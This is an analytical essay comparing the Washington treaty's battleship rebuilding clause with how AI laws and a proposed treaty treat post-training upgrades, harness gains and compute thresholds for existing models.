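At Calabria, nine torpedo bombers from the carrier Eagle attacked Italian cruisers and missed. Four months later, on the night of 11 November 1940, aircraft from the carrier Illustrious attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto. One torpedo sank the Cavour in shallow water. Italy raised her but never returned her to service.

The lack of depth in the old hull may help explain why her Pugliese system failed against a single hit, but the place of the hit and the crew's control of the flooding also mattered. The Duilio, which had the same system in a hull of almost the same width, also took one torpedo that night and was back in service by the following summer. The new battleship Littorio took three and returned sooner. The British torpedoes could also explode beneath a ship, where side protection helped least.

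The Barham had bulges and some extra deck armour, the two improvements the clause named, though she is sometimes counted as an unrebuilt ship. In November 1941 three torpedoes from a German submarine hit her close together. She rolled over and blew up within minutes, killing more than 800 men. The Kongo, which had larger bulges and new machinery, sank after an American submarine torpedoed her in November 1944. These losses show that even a complete rebuilding did not make an old ship safe from submarines. They do not show that bulges were useless, because nobody knows how many hits the same hull would have survived without them.

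The rebuilt American ships faced both torpedoes and bombs at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The Nevada survived one torpedo and at least six bombs because her crew ran her aground, and she returned to the war. The Oklahoma, rebuilt alongside her, capsized after several torpedoes struck within minutes. The Arizona's rebuilding had given her thicker decks, which the treaty allowed as a defence against aircraft, but a Japanese bomb went through them and her forward magazines exploded, killing more than 1,100 of her crew. The Japanese had made the bomb from a heavy armour-piercing naval shell, a type of weapon that the bombing tests of 1921 had not included.

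In September 1943 a German guided bomb also pierced the Warspite's new decks, passed through the ship and blew a hole in her bottom, though she stayed afloat.

Modern design did not guarantee that a ship would survive air attack. Three days after Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft sank the new battleship Prince of Wales in the same attack as the Repulse, which Britain had never fully modernised.

### Hood, Hiei and Kirishima

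The Hood was the largest British ship never fully rebuilt. According to Haze Gray's *World Battleships List*, a massive reconstruction of her was cancelled because of the war. On 24 May 1941 the German battleship Bismarck hit her, a magazine exploded and all but three of more than 1,400 men died.

Historians still disagree about which part of the Hood's armour the fatal shell penetrated, so her loss may not be an argument for thicker decks. The range was well under 20,000 yards, where a heavy shell falls at a fairly shallow angle, so it might have come through her side, which the treaty would have forbidden Britain to strengthen before 1937. The Hood had been one of the strongest ships in the world when the treaty restricted changes to her design. Her loss to a battleship completed in 1940 reflects the age of the fleet as much as the limits on altering it.

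Japan lost two rebuilt ships off Guadalcanal in November 1942. In the first action, the Hiei fought American cruisers and destroyers at night, at ranges so short that many shells flew almost level. Hits disabled her steering, aircraft found her nearby after daylight, and she sank that evening. Two nights after that action, the American battleship Washington, completed in 1941, wrecked the Kirishima with 16-inch shells from about 8,000 yards.

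Guns that could fire nearly 39,000 yards gave the two ships no advantage in these fights. Their thick decks did not help much either, since the danger at short range was to their side armour, which was at most 8 inches thick. The treaty's ban on altering side armour does not fully explain this weakness, because Japan did most of the Hiei's second rebuilding after the treaty had lapsed and could have given her a much thicker belt if it had accepted the weight.

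The Kongo class's added speed was more useful. In October 1942 the Kongo and the Haruna steamed to Guadalcanal, bombarded the American airfield at night with more than 900 heavy shells, and were well away by daylight. A 25-knot battleship would have spent longer within reach of American aircraft, and Japan kept its slower battleships out of most of the campaign. The Nagato, which had the longest-ranged guns of the five ships in the table, did not fire at an enemy ship until October 1944.

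These actions cannot show how much the rebuilding helped, because no two ships met the same attack, and crews, weather, visibility and luck all affected the results. The exception is gun range at Calabria, where ships with the same gun fired in the same action and the rebuilt one could reach an enemy that the others could not.

### The case that the clause worked

Battleships changed much more slowly under the treaty than before it. Haze Gray gives the normal displacement of Britain's Dreadnought, completed in 1906, as 18,110 tons. The treaty lists Britain's Hood, completed in 1920, at 41,200 tons. While the treaty was in force, even the heaviest Japanese rebuilding added only about 6,400 tons. The ban on new ships was the main reason for the slowdown. The rebuilding clause was meant more narrowly to stop navies from evading that ban, and it largely did. No rebuilt ship matched a new battleship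 of the late 1930s, as the Kirishima's fight with the Washington suggests.

John Kuehn, an American military historian and former naval aviator, has made the best-known case that the treaty's limits helped the US Navy. Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's book *Agents of Innovation* under the same title, summarises his argument that the treaty froze battleship construction but still left the US Navy stronger by 1941, and finds this counterintuitive claim fully convincing. According to Acquisition Talk's *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019), limits on capital ships and Pacific bases encouraged gradual innovation away from the battleship.

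The rules also gave planners a stable framework. In the U.S. Naval Institute interview *Agents of Innovation* (2009), Kuehn describes a policy document that the General Board wrote just after the treaty to explain how the fleet would develop under it. The board meant it to last ten years, with annual reviews.

Kuehn's evidence supports the limit on new battleships better than the rules for old ones. In an interview with the naval website CIMSEC, he listed his book's three case studies as battleship modernisation, naval aviation and mobile bases at sea. The last two did more to win the Pacific war. The treaty may have encouraged them by closing off other uses of money and talent, but the rebuilding clause still let navies devote both to modernising old battleships.

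### The case that it wasted money and rewarded bold readings

According to Osprey Publishing's account of the Japanese fleet, rebuilding probably did little for the ships' defences because their dated designs limited what extra armour and bulges could achieve. Japan nevertheless devoted a great deal of money and skilled labour to the work. The losses of the Kongo, Hiei and Kirishima fit Osprey's judgement but do not prove it.

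Whether rebuilding was a waste depends on what else the navies could have bought. Before 1937 the three largest could not have spent the money on new battleships, so the alternatives were carriers, cruisers, aircraft or lower taxes. Three rebuildings like the Warspite's cost about as much as one King George V, but Britain could not lay one down until January 1937, when the Warspite was nearly finished. The case that rebuilding was wasteful is stronger for the work that Britain and Japan started or continued after the building holiday, when old and new ships needed the same dockyards and guns.

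Arms Control Wonk (2012) concludes more broadly that the holiday was "a fiction". By its figures, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, but the competition moved into heavy cruisers and submarines. That conclusion goes too far, because the holiday did stop new battleships in the three largest navies for most of fifteen years. But rivalry continued in the ships that the treaty did not limit, and in changes to old battleships that the rebuilding clause did not cover.

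Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes the treaty as intended to leave each power enough force to defend itself while making an offensive victory too risky to attempt. The rebuilding clause served that aim poorly because it allowed, or at least did not clearly prohibit, greater speed, longer cruising range and longer-ranged guns, all of which helped a fleet to attack as well as defend.

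The state of the fleets in 1939 gives good support to the charge that the treaty rewarded bold readings. Japan, which had taken the most liberties, had modernised nine of its ten capital ships and almost finished the tenth, the Hiei. Britain had argued for the strictest reading in 1924, and according to NavWeaps, eight of its fifteen capital ships still lacked the modern guns and shells when the war began. The treaty was only part of the reason. Britain was also short of money, started its full rebuildings late and could spare only a few ships at a time. But the treaty did not compensate a country that followed a strict reading when its rivals did not.

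Hall defends the naval treaties on political grounds that do not depend on the quality of the ships. He concludes that the treaties failed to halt rivalry but let Britain yield its supremacy to the United States with little friction. The quarrel over gun elevation fits this view because it did no lasting damage to relations.

The ban on changing the main guns was the most successful part of the clause, since only Italy fitted a larger calibre, and it did so under an exception. But the ban may not have restricted the navies much. After the treaty lapsed, Britain kept the existing calibre in the Renown, Valiant and Queen Elizabeth, as Japan did in the Hiei. Italy enlarged the guns of its second pair of ships by 15 mm, as it had with the first pair. Bigger guns needed new turrets and often a stronger hull, and a navy willing to pay for those could by then build a new ship.

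## How far a trained AI model can be improved without a new large training run

Under a training cap, developers could keep improving their existing models, as navies did with their battleships after 1922. On some mathematics and science tests, developers have already improved models by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, for a small fraction of the original cost. The gains are smaller on many other tasks, and some of the improvement comes from running the model for longer, which makes each use more expensive.

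### Four ways to improve a finished model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine what text it produces. Developers set most of them during pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a broad body of data.

Post-training changes the model's parameters again after the initial training, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

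The other two methods do not change the model's parameters. A developer can let the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or have it produce many answers and select one. Either approach requires more inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. A developer can also write a scaffold, or harness, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts.

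| Method | Changes the model? | Would a cap on training compute count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Only if the cap covers training after pre-training |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Only if the cap covers later training, and then perhaps only in part |
| Longer reasoning | No | No |
| Scaffold | No, unless the developer also trains the model to use it | No |

Reinforcement learning is hard to count because much of it consists of running the model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger one at $2.6 million. Generating practice answers took 43.8 per cent of that, grading them took 12.7 per cent, and training took the remaining 43.5 per cent. A cap that treated generating and grading answers as inference would miss more than half of the computation.

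### A common measure for the gains

Ten extra points on a maths test may be a larger or smaller advance than ten points on a test of general knowledge. To compare such gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much extra training would have had the same effect. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in three steps:

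1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, add the improvement and measure the score.
2. Estimate C′, the compute needed to reach that score by training a model without the improvement.
3. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the improved model scores as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute.

One of their examples uses two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with about 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it to judge whether a solution was correct. At about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per solution, the copy trained on 150 million tokens. GPT-3's pre-training used 300 billion, so the fine-tuning took about 0.05 per cent as much computation.

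For each new problem, the small model wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the copy rated highest. It beat the large model, which was fine-tuned on the same training problems but gave only one answer to each new problem. The large model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing the small model's training compute more than 26-fold.

The small model used about 200 times as much computation per problem as a single answer would need. A model's running cost is roughly proportional to its size, so each checked answer cost about eight times as much as one from the large model. The method therefore saved money for someone with a few hard problems, but not for a company answering millions of questions.

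Davidson and colleagues surveyed more than a dozen techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most improved performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and many as much as a more than 20-fold increase. The training these techniques needed typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as pre-training.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
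|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| A scaffold that searches through possible programs | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
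| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 on science and technical tests; over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Teaching a model to use tools might add very little to the training total that a cap limits, as the tool-using model in the first row shows. Caps usually measure training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. Pre-training this model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and teaching it to use the tools took about 10¹⁹, roughly a thousandth as much.

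These figures describe models from 2023 or earlier, and some are shaky. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who had reason to choose tests that favoured their methods. A huge gain may also mean only that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. For one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test, but Davidson and colleagues considered estimates that large implausible. The gains also cannot simply be multiplied together, since two techniques may fix the same mistakes.

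### Reinforcement learning since 2024

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon measured how much this could improve an existing model. It applied reinforcement learning alone to its V3 model to make R1-Zero. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Taking the most common of many answers raised it to 86.7 per cent without further training.

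*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of the compute it used for pre-training.

Scores improved less in science than in maths. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the company's finished reasoning model with the ordinary version of V3. The score on AIME, a maths test, doubled from 39.2 to 79.8 per cent, while the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 59.1 to 71.5 per cent. These two comparisons may understate what reasoning training can add, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model.

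In August 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, which is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, then used the curve to find the compute that matched the reasoning models' scores. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored as well as the curve predicted for a model with nine times the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, its probable base. Across several maths and science tests the gain was around tenfold, although the estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20 per cent to the models' training compute.

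About half of the Claude models' gain came from training and half from letting the model reason for longer. Because such gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean about a threefold gain from each. A cap could cover the gain from training but not the gain from longer reasoning.

The second factor, extended reasoning, made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens per answer, so a developer with a fixed number of chips could give only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. A cap on training would not count this extra computation, but the supply of chips would still limit it.

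#### Diminishing returns

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how scores rise during reinforcement learning. They found an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, R the score after spending compute C, and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, three times C_mid gives 75 per cent of the possible gain and nine times gives 90 per cent. In the longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the results of the second half.

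The ceiling depends partly on the original model, since a larger one reached a higher score, and partly on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for example, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A model that seemed to have reached its limit when a cap took effect could therefore improve again once researchers found a better method.

Results from 2026 suggest that the extra training can still be small. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes fine-tuning an existing 30-billion-parameter model on 338,000 worked solutions, followed by 200 rounds of reinforcement learning with about 205,000 attempts at problems in total. The paper reports strong reasoning on olympiad problems, which are among the hardest in school mathematics. Another model of the same size used about 26.6 million examples for fine-tuning alone,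 though for a much wider range of tasks.

### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, which suggests a limit to how far it can improve an old model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that models trained with the methods of the time remained within the reasoning abilities of their base models. The paper suggests that better exploration, or training in which the model interacts with its surroundings over many steps, might remove the limit.

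The evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 tries has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,024. Suppose a base model has that success rate on every problem in a test, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve half of them every time and never solve the rest. Its score on one try rises from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 1,024 tries falls from 99.4 per cent to 50 per cent.

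In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on 48,000 maths problems and found a milder version of this pattern. Scores on a single try usually rose, but the share of problems solved when the models had 1,024 tries at each often fell, especially in maths.

A reasoning task called BoxNet was an exception. One of the models had rarely solved it before training. After training, its score on a single try rose from 3.8 per cent to 9.9 per cent, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34 per cent to 51 per cent.

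Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the model's answers before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's answers to the same question. They had only 16 base-model answers per question, so the base model may also use those strategies, but too rarely to appear among them.

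Whether further training adds new ability or only draws out what the base model already has matters less for a training cap than it may seem. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries is of little use unless someone can tell which answer is right. Training it to succeed every time makes it useful enough to sell, or dangerous, even if the training adds no new ability. The base model's limits matter more for problems it almost never solves, because reinforcement learning then has few correct answers to reward.

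#### Gains that do not spread

Improvement in one field does not reliably carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues trained their two models on the same maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to one model's training improved its coding but did not help on every task.

Epoch AI's evidence is more favourable. Only about 10 per cent of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning models did little better than ordinary ones at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. But most standard tests have answers that a program can check easily, and such tasks suit reinforcement learning best. The 10 per cent figure may therefore understate the share of ordinary work that would benefit little.

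### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that gives AI models no instructions, so they must work out the rules by playing. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The other harness uses OpenAI's system for managing context, the material available to the model at each step. This harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

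ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
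| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

*Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.*

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the better harness raises the score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so a limit on training would not have covered the improvement. The better harness was also cheaper at every setting, whereas gains without training usually raise the cost of inference.

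Part of the gain came from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to keep this reasoning as they work. The standard harness discarded it after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning brought the test closer to normal use of the product, and a developer whose products already kept it could not make the same gain again.

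Both scores belong to the same new model, so they also don't measure progress over time. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to work on pre-training and reinforcement learning, among other things. Its older GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises comparisons of that figure with Astra's 99.9 per cent, including one in TNW's own coverage, because they credit the model with the effect of the harness. When both models use the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, and this gain is due to the new model.

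A better harness improved the older model but did not bring it level with the newer one. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory and tested it on the public games, its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with a sixth of the output tokens. This was still well below Astra's score without the memory. Astra was tested on a different, semi-private set of games. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower official score suggests that these were harder, so the comparison probably favours the older model.

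More elaborate scaffolds do not always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry to its ARC-AGI-3 competition that did best with all its extra components turned off. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's result amounts to human-level general intelligence.

### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

For several years, OpenAI trained each main version of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

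Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. By Epoch's rough figures, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match its performance. OpenAI could have applied the methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but the experiments would have taken more time and compute than it could spare while competing with other companies.

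GPT-5 was a new model, not an upgrade of an old one, but OpenAI could probably have made it even under a cap that prohibited training runs larger than GPT-4.5's. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so a limit on all research compute might have had a different effect.

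Epoch expected post-training to need more compute over time. Until 2024, developers typically used about 1 per cent as much compute for it as for pre-training. Epoch cites one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, a rate at which it would equal pre-training compute after eight months. Epoch therefore expected the rapid growth to last little more than a year, and the next main version of GPT to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The first improvements to an old model might use too little compute to reach a cap, but later ones could require training runs as large as those the cap was meant to prevent.

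## How AI rules treat changes to existing models, and what the naval record suggests

The European Union, California and New York allow developers to keep improving their AI models, but each has a test for when later training brings a model or a company under its safety and reporting rules. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would go further and cap the training of existing models. Neither these laws nor the draft treaty sets a numerical limit on improvements that need no training, such as better harnesses.

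### Europe's one-third test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", a term for risks specific to the most advanced models. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

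The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. Even then, the company normally has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the company must meet all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

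The one-third test applies only to those other than the original provider. Further training by the original provider always counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. A provider could therefore double the compute used to train its model without legally creating a new one, though it would still have to keep the documentation up to date. The 10²⁵ threshold applies to cumulative compute, so later training could push an older model over it.

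*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third compute threshold. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on its V3 model greatly improved its maths but took 3.75 per cent as much compute as pre-training, about a ninth of the threshold. If another company had done the same work on V3, the compute test would not have made that company a provider.

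The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities, and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of what the model can do, even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The signatories of the Washington treaty had no regulator with this discretion and no court.

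### California and New York count later training

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages.

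The definition in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The two state laws are weaker on companies that modify someone else's model. They define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ test. A company that downloads a powerful model and trains it a little further has not used that much itself, so the laws probably don't cover it, although their wording leaves some doubt. Europe's test targets such companies, but even very large upgrades by the original provider do not count as new models under it.

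The first version of New York's frontier AI law also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training one model, usually smaller, on the output of another. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this rule. A developer could now improve a large model, distil it into a small one and release only the small one, which would not count as a frontier model. A large developer would still have to assess the risks of using the original model internally.

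Both states require a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Neither law defines "substantially". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial, and New York can fine them for breaking those frameworks. A developer that sets a lenient test can easily comply. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports but do not need a framework, so they have even less guidance on when a change is substantial.

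California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must also consider whether people other than the developer could check which models the definition covers. The Washington treaty scheduled only one technical review, eight years after it came into force.

### A draft treaty that would cap upgrades

The European and American laws attach duties to large models but do not forbid training them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, proposes a cap on training. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would administer it.

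| Size of a training run | New model | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Under the draft, any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training, whatever the method. A developer therefore could not resume pre-training an old model and claim the higher limit for new models.

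The agreement has a lower limit because many powerful models already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released many of these, so the agreement could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. The Washington negotiators faced a similar problem with old battleships.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, and for exchanging inventories and notices of replacement. They do not mention the rebuilding clause in those passages, and they do not make the comparisons with it that follow. They also caution that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure, not that it will work.

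The cap on post-training is low enough to affect real projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 3.75 per cent of that is about 1.1 × 10²³, just over the limit. But some useful upgrades need far less compute. Teaching an early model to use tools took about a thousandth of the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP.

#### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues expect a cap on compute to weaken over time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued for five years, a developer at the cap could match a model that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. They also worry about sudden discoveries that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, which could come with little warning.

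They would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that otherwise developers would use better methods to make up for the lost compute. The US Navy did something similar when it gave its 14-inch guns a heavier shell instead of a larger calibre.

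Restrictions on research would be much harder to check than a limit on gun calibre. A researcher can have a useful idea without using many chips, and an inspector cannot easily tell why one training run worked better than another. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out what those people were working on.

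### One model, four upgrades

To see how the rules treat repeated changes, suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and someone then improves it in four rounds of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each.

| | Share of original compute added in this round | Share added so far | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| First round | 20% | 20% | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Second round | 20% | 40% | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |
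| Third round | 20% | 60% | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Fourth round | 20% | 80% | 10.8 × 10²⁵ |

An outside company doing this work in Europe would use well under one-third of the original compute in each round, but far more than one-third across all four. The European Commission applies its test to "the modification" and does not explain in its FAQ whether successive modifications count as one. If they do, the company becomes a provider in the second round. If they do not, it could continue with rounds of this size indefinitely without becoming one. The Kongo's two rebuildings raised the same question about the 3,000-ton limit.

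The starting point would also be uncertain if several companies modified a model in turn. Each might calculate the one-third threshold from the version it received instead of from the original model. Three increases of just under one-third would then multiply the compute by almost 2.4 without any company crossing the threshold.

If the original developer does the work, Europe still treats the result as the same model. In California and New York, the total passes 10²⁶ in the fourth round, and the model becomes a frontier model. Adding up the compute prevents evasion here, but the total matters only when it first passes the threshold. If the model had started at 2 × 10²⁶, it would have been a frontier model from the start, and further training would not change its status under the compute test. The developer would then have to report an upgrade only if it considered the change substantial.

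Under the MIRI draft, each of these rounds would be 120 times the limit. But the draft limits single runs and has no rule for adding them together, so a developer could still proceed in smaller steps. Two runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would total 1.8 × 10²³, though neither would exceed the limit. Both would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could refuse the second.

Under the draft, runs below 10²² FLOP would not need approval, and clusters of up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would fall outside its monitored facilities. Such a cluster could do slightly less than 10²² FLOP in a week, so eleven weekly runs on the same model could bring the total above 10²³. The draft restricts research into training methods designed to evade its thresholds, but ordinary fine-tuning in instalments needs no new method. Counting later runs toward a model's total, as California does,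 would close this gap in the rules, but inspectors would still not see what small clusters were doing.

### How the AI rules answer the naval questions

The table compares the AI rules with the rebuilding clause on the points that caused trouble for navies.

| | Rebuilding clause, 1922 | European Union | California and New York | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or allowance | 3,000 tons a ship | One-third of original compute, for outsiders | 10²⁶ operations in total | 10²³ FLOP a run |
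| Do repeated changes add up? | Disputable | Unclear for outsiders | Yes, for the developer's own training | No |
| Improvements without training, or unlisted work on ships | Disputable | Outside the compute test | Outside the compute total | Outside the compute limits |
| Who reports a change? | Nobody | The provider, in its documentation | The developer, if it considers the change substantial | The government, before a run above 10²² FLOP |
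| Exceptions for weaker parties | France and Italy | Some open-source models | Smaller companies; academic research in New York | None in the training limits |

#### Fixed and proportional allowances

A fixed allowance permits a proportionally larger change to a small model, just as 3,000 tons did for a small ship. The MIRI draft's 10²³ FLOP is about 2.5 per cent of the training compute Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.1 per cent of that for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with weaker models could therefore catch up somewhat, while the most powerful models would improve little. That suits an agreement aimed mainly at the most capable systems.

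Europe's proportional test has the opposite effect. For a very large model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, one-third is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train DeepSeek-R1 eight times. A company could add that much training to the model without becoming a provider, but a much smaller project on a small model would make it one.

California considered a fixed threshold in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That was 30 per cent of the computation used to train a model at the bill's 10²⁶ threshold, close to Europe's one-third, but the share would have fallen as models grew.

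#### Work the rules do not list

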